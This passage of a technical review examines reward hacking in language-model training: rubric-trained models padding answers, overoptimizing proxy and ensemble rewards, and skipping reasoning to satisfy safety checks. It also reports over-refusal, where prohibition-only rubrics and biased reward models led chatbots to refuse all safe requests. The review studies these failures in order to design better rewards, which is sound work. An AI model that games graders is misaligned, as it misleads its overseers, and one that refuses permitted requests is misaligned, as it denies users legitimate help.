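where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that it holds and 0 if not. The short answer earns 3 + 2 for the first two criteria and 1 for avoiding the fault, or 6/9. The padded answer earns 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 and nothing for the last criterion, or 8/9. The grader has made no mistake. Under the formula for the ideal trained model, with $\beta$ at 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the padded answer relative to the short one by about nine.

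The short answer would score higher only if the false-claim criterion had a weight above 3. Even then, the criterion is yes or no, so an answer with ten false claims would lose the same number of points as an answer with one. The rubric doesn't penalize length, because no criterion mentions it.

The rubric ranks the best possible answer first, since an answer with all four points and no false claim would score 9/9. A model that could reliably write such answers could not score higher by writing anything else. But a small model that covers more material will make more mistakes, and here the credit for the extra coverage offsets the penalty for those mistakes.

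*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from training on medical rubrics. A user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model answered, signed off as "Qwen", and then started again three times. It listed the same antihistamines in four places. In one of the paper's science examples, the model correctly calculated the work done by a force, then added a "verification" step that wrongly described the force field as conservative and contradicted the result.

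### Why faults are harder to list

Someone writing a rubric can start from a good answer and list what it contains, but has no similar source for faults. An answer about colds can recommend the wrong drug, invent a study, frighten the user, make the useful sentence hard to find or repeat itself, and the writer has to predict before training begins which of these a model will do. The model may also develop new faults during training.

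A catch-all criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers many faults at once, but it is hard to grade. The grader has to check every claim in the answer, which may take more medical knowledge than it has, whereas it can credit a criterion that requires specific content by finding one passage.

The instructions for writing rubrics can add to the imbalance. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to give essential items a weight of 5 and pitfalls only −1 or −2, although the weights they set by hand for training were much closer together. They also required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A "Does not mention" pitfall penalizes an omission, so it is a presence criterion with the sign reversed.

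Ryu and colleagues describe the problem in terms of recall, the share of the wanted material that an answer contains, and precision, the share of the answer that is both wanted and correct. A rubric made mostly of presence criteria measures recall. After they trained a model on such medical rubrics, its recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but its precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%.

### Is the imbalance really the cause?

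Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence is correlational. Length, false claims and scores on presence criteria all rose during the same training, and the researchers did not test the effect of changing the rubrics. Ryu and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with a different grader and got an even stronger reversal, with the trained model preferred to the untrained one on only 3.1% of prompts. They then had a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria, and trained again. That share rose to only 8.5%, and on HealthBench it fell from 7.1% to 6.3%.

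So the small weight on absence criteria can't be the whole explanation. The result is still compatible with an incomplete rubric, because penalizing the listed faults more heavily doesn't penalize the unlisted ones. Whether adding negative criteria works better is a separate question.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a rival explanation, also based mainly on medical rubrics. When a reward adds up points for each criterion, an answer that misses the one vital criterion can make up the loss by meeting several easy ones. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 100. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it. Adding a needless high-risk test made almost no difference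 (+0.3), because no criterion forbade it.

The last of these edits exposes a gap in the rubric, while the first two have more to do with how the rubric adds up points. The key recommendation was one of 20 or 30 criteria, so losing it barely lowered the total score.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the summed criteria. Its score on HealthBench's full rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a held-out set of criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. When the researchers kept the wording of the training criteria but gave credit only for whole groups of them, the held-out score recovered to 34.9. Limiting the length or tripling the weight of critical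 criteria barely changed it.

Addition therefore explains part of the loss, but about two thirds of it remained after the change. Missing criteria plausibly explain some of the rest. This experiment also comes closest to a medical standard, since physicians wrote the criteria. A language model applied them, but in a separate test its agreement with physicians (0.62) was close to the average physician's (0.65).

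The reversal doesn't happen in every domain. In the same work, two judge models that weren't given a rubric almost always preferred the trained model in creative and practical writing. In science they disagreed sharply, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90.3%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. Preferences without a rubric can therefore depend on which model is judging, so agreement among Mahmoud and colleagues' three judges is stronger evidence than any one judge's score.

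Medical rubric training does not always produce padding. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that average answer length fell from 683 tokens to 364, but cautions that short answers can also reflect shortcuts.

### Prohibitions and refusal

Some safety rules are presence criteria, so the medical results probably apply to them fairly directly. For example, Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists safety caveats and suggestions of professional help among the model's default behaviors, but a user who only wants to vent can turn those suggestions off if there are no signs of risk. A fixed criterion such as "suggests professional help" would reward the suggestion even when the user had turned it off.

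Many other safety rules are prohibitions. All seven of the constitution's hard constraints name things that Claude should never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. If a rubric contains only prohibitions, the reward formula above reduces to

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_k |w_k|\,g_k}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

and any answer that does nothing forbidden scores 1. "I can't help with that" always qualifies, whatever the user asked.

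When a rubric contains only prohibitions, a refusal gets full marks, and a helpful answer can match it only by breaking none of the rules. Take a rubric for questions about household chemicals with three prohibitions, weighted 3, 3 and 2, where the score is the share of the total weight an answer keeps. If a helpful answer has a 5% chance of losing credit under one of the heavier rules, either because it breaks the rule or because the grader wrongly marks it as doing so, it averages 0.98. A refusal scores 1 every time, even when the question is harmless, such as how to remove limescale.

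Anthropic's constitution describes refusal as "always compatible with Claude's hard constraints" but warns that overcaution has serious downsides. Bai and colleagues similarly observed in 2022 that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless.

A bare refusal would score only 1/9 on the antibiotics rubric. Medical rubrics therefore push a model toward saying too much, while prohibitions push it toward saying nothing. Both leave out rules that their writers took for granted. The medical rubric doesn't penalize padding, and the list of prohibitions doesn't require an answer.

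*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports this outcome in early training runs that used only harmful prompts and a reward for safety. The reward quickly reached its maximum, answers became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. The reward was a general safety score rather than a rubric, so the result supports the argument about incentives but doesn't show how a model games specific written rules.

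*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses different standards for harmful and harmless prompts to keep the model from learning "a blanket refusal policy". But including harmless prompts doesn't always prevent the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. In conversations, the model got better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones, until a later stage of training reversed the trend. The report doesn't isolate the cause, but at that ratio refusal would have been the right answer on most tasks.

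A rubric that combines prohibitions with required disclaimers could still make refusal the easiest way to score well. For a question about mixing cleaning products, it might forbid dangerous instructions and require advice to contact a professional. A perfect grader would then give full marks to "I can't help with that, but please contact a qualified professional", even if the user only wanted to know which products to keep apart. None of these experiments trained a model on such a rubric, so it is unknown how readily a model would learn to give that response.

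## Does it matter how safety and helpfulness scores are combined?

People who write a safety rule usually mean it as a limit. If the rule forbids instructions for making a weapon, no amount of clarity or detail should make up for breaking it. A weighted sum turns the rule into points, so a model that breaks it can make up the lost points with a higher helpfulness score. Whether breaking the rule increases the total reward depends on how the developers combine the scores.

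### Four formulas and one example

Suppose a user asks how burglars get past door locks. The model can refuse, explain the common weaknesses and how to fix them, or give step-by-step instructions for defeating a particular lock. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, $h$, and for safety, $s$. The table shows invented scores and the rewards they produce under a weighted sum, $h + ws$, and a product, $hs$.

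| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Sum, $w=0.1$ | Sum, $w=1$ | Sum, $w=10$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| Careful help | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 9.8 | 0.72 |
| Unsafe help | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.20 |

The sum ranks unsafe help first at a safety weight of 0.1, careful help first at 1, and refusal first at 10. Careful help ranks first at any weight between about 0.29 and 7. But developers normally use one weight for many prompts, and the range can be narrower on other prompts. On a more sensitive question, where a careful answer can include little and scores only 0.3 for helpfulness, the range is only 1 to 2. A weight of 5 would then produce careful help on the first question and a refusal on the second.

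Multiplying the two scores favors careful help on both questions, with no weight to set. An answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. Above zero, however, more helpfulness can still make up for less safety. If the unsafe answer had a safety score of 0.75, its reward would be 0.75, which is higher than the reward for careful help. The percentage change in each score determines whether the reward rises, so a 12% increase in helpfulness outweighs a 10% drop in safety.

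A pass-or-fail gate gives a reward of $h$ if the safety score reaches a limit and zero otherwise. Careful help passes a limit of 0.85 and gets the highest reward, but only refusal passes a limit of 0.95. The limit matters as much as the weight did, but it is easier to interpret because developers can set a minimum for safety without deciding how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth.

Constrained optimization also sets a limit, but usually on the average over many answers. Training maximizes

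$$\mathbb{E}[h] + \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[s] - \tau\bigr)$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $\lambda$ is a multiplier that rises while average safety is below the limit and falls when it is above. At any moment this is a weighted sum, but the training process finds the weight.

A limit on the average is weaker than a gate. With $\tau$ at 0.85, the model in the example does best by giving careful help 93% of the time and unsafe help 7% of the time. The multiplier settles at about 0.29, the weight at which the sum is equal for those two answers. With $\tau$ at 0.95, the best mixture is half careful help and half refusals. A developer who wants no unsafe answers therefore needs a limit on each answer. Both results leave out the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

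### What heavier weights did in Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues use a weighted sum as their safety reward. They fitted the weights, but also tried the hand-set ones from the earlier bomb-making example, which range from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content, with 1/3 for an answer with flaws of style. They trained one medium-sized model with these hand-set weights and another with every weight multiplied by ten.

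| Weights on the rules | Outputs without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

Two column headings in the paper's appendix appear to be swapped, since its text describes the hand-set weights as safer and more prone to over-refusal than the fitted ones. The table above follows the text.

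Compared with the fitted weights, the tenfold weights raised safety by four points and over-refusal by six. Some developers might find that trade-off worthwhile. A model of the same size trained on human safety data was about as safe (99.3%) but answered only 75.3% of safe requests. All these figures are automatic scores based on the training criteria.

Heavier weights led to more over-refusal, which is slightly surprising because the rules also penalize refusing a safe request, and heavier weights multiply that penalty too. Prompts wrongly marked for refusal may be part of the reason, because heavier weights also increase the reward for refusing them.

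The smaller hand-set weights had almost no effect on style. They give an ideal refusal only two thirds of a point more than one with stylistic flaws, so if the learned preference reward model scores the flawed version a full point higher, the flawed version gets the higher total. The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the other scores in the sum, so developers who replace the learned model may have to set the weights again.

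### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 uses a product. In August 2025, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave the reward for answer $i$ as

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

The safety score $s_i$ is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the written safety policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for a borderline or minor one. The helpfulness score $h_i$ is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer helps indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives.

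Before reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tune the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that redirects the user. OpenAI had previously trained its models only to comply or refuse, which worked badly when a request could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Its earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused without explanation when someone asked for the same information more bluntly. GPT-5 declined even the technical version, but explained why, pointed to fireworks safety standards, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

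Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches by training two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear. It was about equally safe on the other prompts, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

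Among the automatic scores, helpfulness on malicious requests rose the most, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives 1 to a bare refusal and 3 to a reply with concrete alternatives. The human comparison is better evidence because the reviewers chose the more helpful answer without using that scale.

Under safe completions, a refusal has to be helpful as well as safe to score well. Mu and colleagues' rules gave full marks to a one-sentence apology and treated anything further as a fault. Under the new reward, the same apology is perfectly safe, but if it scores 0.1 for helpfulness, its total reward is only 0.1. A refusal that gives a reason and a useful alternative might get 0.5.

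That incentive comes from counting a good refusal as helpful, not from multiplying the scores. When the safety score is 1, the product is $h$, and a sum would give the better refusal the same extra 0.4. Yuan and colleagues changed the fine-tuning examples and the reward together, so their comparison can't show how much the product contributed.

The graded safety score may have had its own effect. Reviewers rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe, and an automatic grader also rated its violations as milder. Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores would encourage milder violations, because a minor violation keeps part of its reward while a severe one loses all of it, whereas a gate gives both zero.

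Rewarding alternatives could also produce a new kind of boilerplate. In one of the paper's training examples, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The approved answer declines, says stealing is illegal, and suggests saving up for the earbuds, an alternative the user hardly needed to hear. Yuan and colleagues measured safety, severity and helpfulness, but not how often the model repeats the same redirections.

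### Vetoes in rubric training

Adding scores together is also standard in rubric training, even for criteria that sound absolute. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model that essential criteria cover "critical facts or safety checks" and that omitting one "invalidates the response". Yet their weighted formula only deducts points when one is missed, so an answer with the wrong painkiller dose could still score 0.66 in the earlier example.

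Later designs enforce such criteria with a veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) adds pass-or-fail criteria to block known tricks and multiplies the ordinary rubric score by all of them:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{k} s_k$$

Each $s_k$ is 1 if the answer passes criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation removes all the reward. According to *CARE*, Huang and colleagues had already used similar vetoes successfully in 2025.

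A veto of this kind can backfire when scores are negative. If an answer has a score of −2, multiplying by zero raises it to 0, so breaking the rule improves the score. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a similar problem in robotics, where scaling down the reward after a violation also scaled down the penalties for wasteful movement. The fix was to make every term in the reward non-negative. OpenAI's method avoids the problem because the two scores it multiplies both lie between 0 and 1. Scores from a learned preference reward model, however, can easily be negative.

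For image generators, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a one-sided veto:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

where $z$ is the preference reward and $v$ is 1 if a check detects a known trick and 0 otherwise. A violation cancels a positive reward but leaves a negative one alone. Avoiding the violation earns nothing, so the check doesn't give the model anything new to aim at. That matters for safety rules because a refusal collects full marks from a list of prohibitions that pays for compliance. The drawback is that an answer with a negative score loses nothing more by breaking the rule.

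*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the best comparison of adding up scores with stricter ways of combining them, using mainly medical rubrics. Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause naming something that voids its credit, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric then adds up the groups' scores.

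Under this scheme, meeting one criterion adds little reward unless the rest of its group is likely to be met. In a group of four, if each of the other three is met half the time, independently, meeting the fourth earns an eighth of the group's weight on average. The failure clauses also penalize faults that no criterion mentions. The needless high-risk test that left the summed reward unchanged lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points out of 100.

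A small model trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' held-out criteria, compared with 26.0 for one trained on the sum. Models did almost as well when each group could earn partial credit (36.3) or when the grader gave one overall score on the original checklist (36.7), so the researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing scoring is better. In medicine, the gain came from not letting any criterion earn points by itself. All these models still scored well below the untrained model, and the ProRubric model's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric adds the groups' scores together, so extra material still earned points.

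All-or-nothing scoring also makes learning harder. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers to the same prompt received identical rewards. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from such sets. A strict safety gate would have the same problem on prompts where the model seldom produces an answer that passes. A refusal may be the only answer in the set that passes, and training will then reinforce it.

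### Letting training find the weight

Constrained training of language models dates from 2023, when Dai, Pan and colleagues published *Safe RLHF*. They had people compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm data, with a cost of zero marking the boundary between safe and unsafe. Both models learned from human preference data rather than a written rubric, although the safety labels followed 14 written categories of harm.

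The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead and solved

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\bigl[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained model's parameters, $J_R$ is the average reward, and $J_C$ is the average cost plus an adjustable margin. Training alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$. While $J_C$ is above zero, $\lambda$ grows and training penalizes harm more heavily. Once the model meets the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more.

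For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The low and high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated those models below the one with the adjustable multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% by human labels. The rounds also added new human comparisons and new hostile prompts, so the constraint wasn't the only cause.

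A limit can also cap a proxy reward that stops being useful once it gets too high. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on everyday dialogue, with no safety rules. They used two automatic rewards, one for overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent. For each reward, they found the level above which increases lowered a separate measure of quality. They then trained the model to reach those levels while keeping it as close as possible to its starting point. In their best version, a reward's multiplier can become negative, which penalizes the model for exceeding that reward's level.

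Limiting the rewards did better than a fixed weighting and held up better when training ran three times as long. The result depended on where the researchers set the limits. When they lowered the limits by 10%, quality leveled off sooner, and when they raised them by 10%, the model again optimized the rewards past the point where they were useful.

Newer work addresses weaknesses in Safe RLHF (2023). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and tries to supply such a guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes the amount of memory and computation needed to train three models. Standard theory guarantees convergence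 only for the average of the models seen during training, but developers release the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that problem and allows minimum thresholds on several goals at once. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost as the model writes, without changing its parameters.

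### How a limit depends on its grader

A minimum safety score, or gate, prevents helpfulness from making up for low safety. With a gate at 0.85, an answer that scores 0.84 for safety is excluded however helpful it is. A gate also works despite some grading mistakes that would change the result under a sum or product. If the grader in the lock example gives unsafe help a safety score of 0.8 instead of 0.2, unsafe help scores highest under the sum with a weight of 1 (1.8 against 1.7) and under the product (0.80 against 0.72). The gate still excludes it.

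If the mistaken score is 0.86, however, the unsafe answer passes the gate and receives a reward of 1.0, the highest of any answer. Training pushes the model toward such answers. Among the answers that pass, the most helpful receive the highest reward, and on sensitive questions these will often include answers whose harm the grader has underestimated. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe with 95.62% accuracy in the first round, but with only about 85% in the next two. A guarantee that the average cost stays below a limit applies to the cost this model assigns, which may differ from the harm people would see.

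Safety criteria that wrongly flag good answers encourage refusal, and a veto strengthens the effect. In a weighted sum, a false alarm removes only that criterion's weight from the reward, but under a veto it removes the entire reward. If a rubric has ten veto criteria and each wrongly flags 2% of good answers, independently of the others, about 18% of good answers receive no reward.

A model can also meet a limit in a way its designers didn't intend. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents on safety rubrics, deducts 0.6 when the reasoning in the final response is empty, because a model might leave out its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety constraints. A veto also covers only the faults that someone has listed, so turning some criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics into vetoes would not have added the criteria that were missing.

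Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs some access to the true measure of quality, for example by pausing training to ask human raters. Safety limits need the same kind of check. A score of 0.85 may indicate an acceptable answer when training begins but a worse one after the model has spent weeks learning what the grader accepts, so people have to keep reading the answers that barely pass.

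## How does this differ from overoptimizing a learned preference reward model?

A learned preference reward model gives misleading scores mainly on responses that its training data don't cover, while a rubric can give misleading scores even when the grader applies it perfectly. Both can be overoptimized, which means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings higher true quality. Researchers measured this in learned reward models before rubric training became common.

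### Overoptimization curves

True quality usually means human judgment, which is too expensive to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, with no safety rules. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized a language model against each one, and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

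They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

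Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model). Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It falls back to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times larger, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted their results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They think the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very early in training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

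Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, changing how far along the curve training went without raising the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, though Liu and colleagues later found, similarly, that KL penalties failed to prevent a collapse in training against graders that don't reason.

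Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the evidence that the score rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this formula.

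Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the largest KL divergence that the developers allow. Whichever of $\log M$ and $K$ is smaller sets the ceiling. With few comparisons, letting the model drift further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. With many, a tight limit on drift wastes some of what the data could teach. The logarithm appears because choosing a good answer resembles picking the largest of many random draws. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average, so each extra draw adds less than the one before.

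Aouad and colleagues used general chat prompts, a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it is clearer that the score grows slowly than which formula it follows. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The researchers selected among answers that a fixed model had already written, and they have not tested the law with human preferences or reinforcement learning.

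### Thin data, and what ensembles fix

Random error in a reward model can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then improves quality by only half as much as the scores suggest, but a higher proxy score still means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. If the longer answer was better in every training comparison, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, whatever their length. That does no harm until the language model starts writing answers far longer than any in the data because they get the highest scores.

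Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that the training data do little to determine how a reward model scores such answers. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. At the largest model size, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of them increased their disagreement.

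Averaging the scores of reward models that make different mistakes should cancel some of those mistakes, and it did so modestly in an experiment on summarization. Summaries selected by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five such models that shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble of five from separate runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same kind of data, but another language model without that training also favored the ensembles.

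However, all five members made some of the same mistakes, so the ensemble made them too. In reinforcement learning for helpful dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate the same way.

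Training for factual accuracy instead made the summaries shorter, and they left out numbers. This looks less like a problem of too little data, because a summary that claims less contains fewer errors. The reward measured accuracy correctly but did not require the summary to be informative. A list of prohibitions similarly gives a model an incentive to refuse.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic, which covers both reward models and language models acting as graders. If each of $J$ judges has an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, the average of their scores has an error of variance

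$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes 40% of the variance, about as much as 1.7 independent judges would. Adding more judges can never remove more than half.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error all the judges share. If every judge gives an extra point for an apology, the scores look exactly as they would if an apology really made an answer one point better. Telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence, such as human ratings. The same limit applies to a panel of rubric graders, even when they all agree.

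Developers can also lower the reward for answers on which the ensemble members disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that such methods help in practice but that there is mostly no principle for choosing among them, and proposes reward models that output a distribution of possible scores. Answers about which the reward model is confidently wrong remain difficult for any method of this kind.

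### The reward model that led to refusing everything

An OpenAI safety project shows how training a preference reward model on sparse data can go wrong. To build the human-data baseline for Rule Based Rewards, Mu and colleagues asked annotators to rank four answers to each safety-related prompt, then trained a reward model on the rankings. After the first training run, the chatbot refused every safe request in the evaluation, which also gave it a perfect safety score.

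The instructions asked annotators to collect varied answers but didn't specify how often the answers to a safe request should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe requests had a refusal ranked low. Across the data, annotators ranked refusals high three times as often as they ranked them low. The resulting reward model scored a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer, so a chatbot that refused everything lost almost no reward on safe requests and earned high scores on harmful ones. The safety rankings had this effect even though they made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

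This was an estimation error. The annotators knew that the chatbot should answer safe requests, and nobody had told them to prefer refusals, but the data contained too few examples of a safe request being refused. To correct this, the researchers replaced one of the poorer answers to each safe request with a refusal from a hand-made list of about 50. The chatbot trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything, though it still refused more safe requests than the one trained with rules.

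Mu and colleagues state that rule-based rewards "are not subject to this issue", because the rules directly penalize the model whenever it refuses a safe prompt during training. There is decent evidence that direct scoring helps. Adding the rules to the corrected human-data reward model reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points, and adding them to another overcautious reward model, trained on outdated safety data, reduced it by 10.

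As a general claim, though, it is too strong, since the penalty works only if the grader notices the refusal. The researchers measured how often the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one with graders of different sizes:

| Grader | Safe requests | Requests for a soft refusal | Requests for a hard refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 32.7% | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Small | 17.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
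| Medium | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Largest | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

At every grader size, errors were most common on safe requests. The worse answers in these comparisons had various faults, so the table doesn't show how many were refusals. But the smallest grader correctly judged whether an answer contained a plain statement of inability only 6% of the time, and models trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

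The penalty also depends on correct prompt labels, since the rules reward refusing any safe request that is wrongly marked for refusal. Direct scoring removes the risk of unbalanced rankings, but it depends on the grader and the prompt labels. This was a good tradeoff with OpenAI's largest grader but probably not with its smallest.

### Errors among the best answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied which errors in a proxy reward do the most damage. Their analysis applies to any such reward, and they used it to improve rubrics for general, medical and financial questions.

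They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The proxy reward depends only on true quality. It may scramble the order of the answers, but its values must still be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If training reaches the ideal distribution given by the formula with $e^{r/\beta}$, the chance that the trained model's answer beats one from the starting model is

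$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where $u$ is a proxy reward, $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answer that receives it, and $w(u)$ is the weight that training gives to that answer. As $\beta$ gets smaller, almost all the weight goes to answers with a proxy reward close to 1. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so a good proxy and a bad one can be compared at the same distance from the starting model.

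Suppose the proxy ranks the lower 90% of answers correctly but reverses the top tenth, so that the best answer of all gets 0.9 and an answer at the 90th percentile gets 1. The formula then gives these win rates:

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Correct ranking | Top tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 0.03 | 2.51 | 0.970 | 0.924 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.919 |
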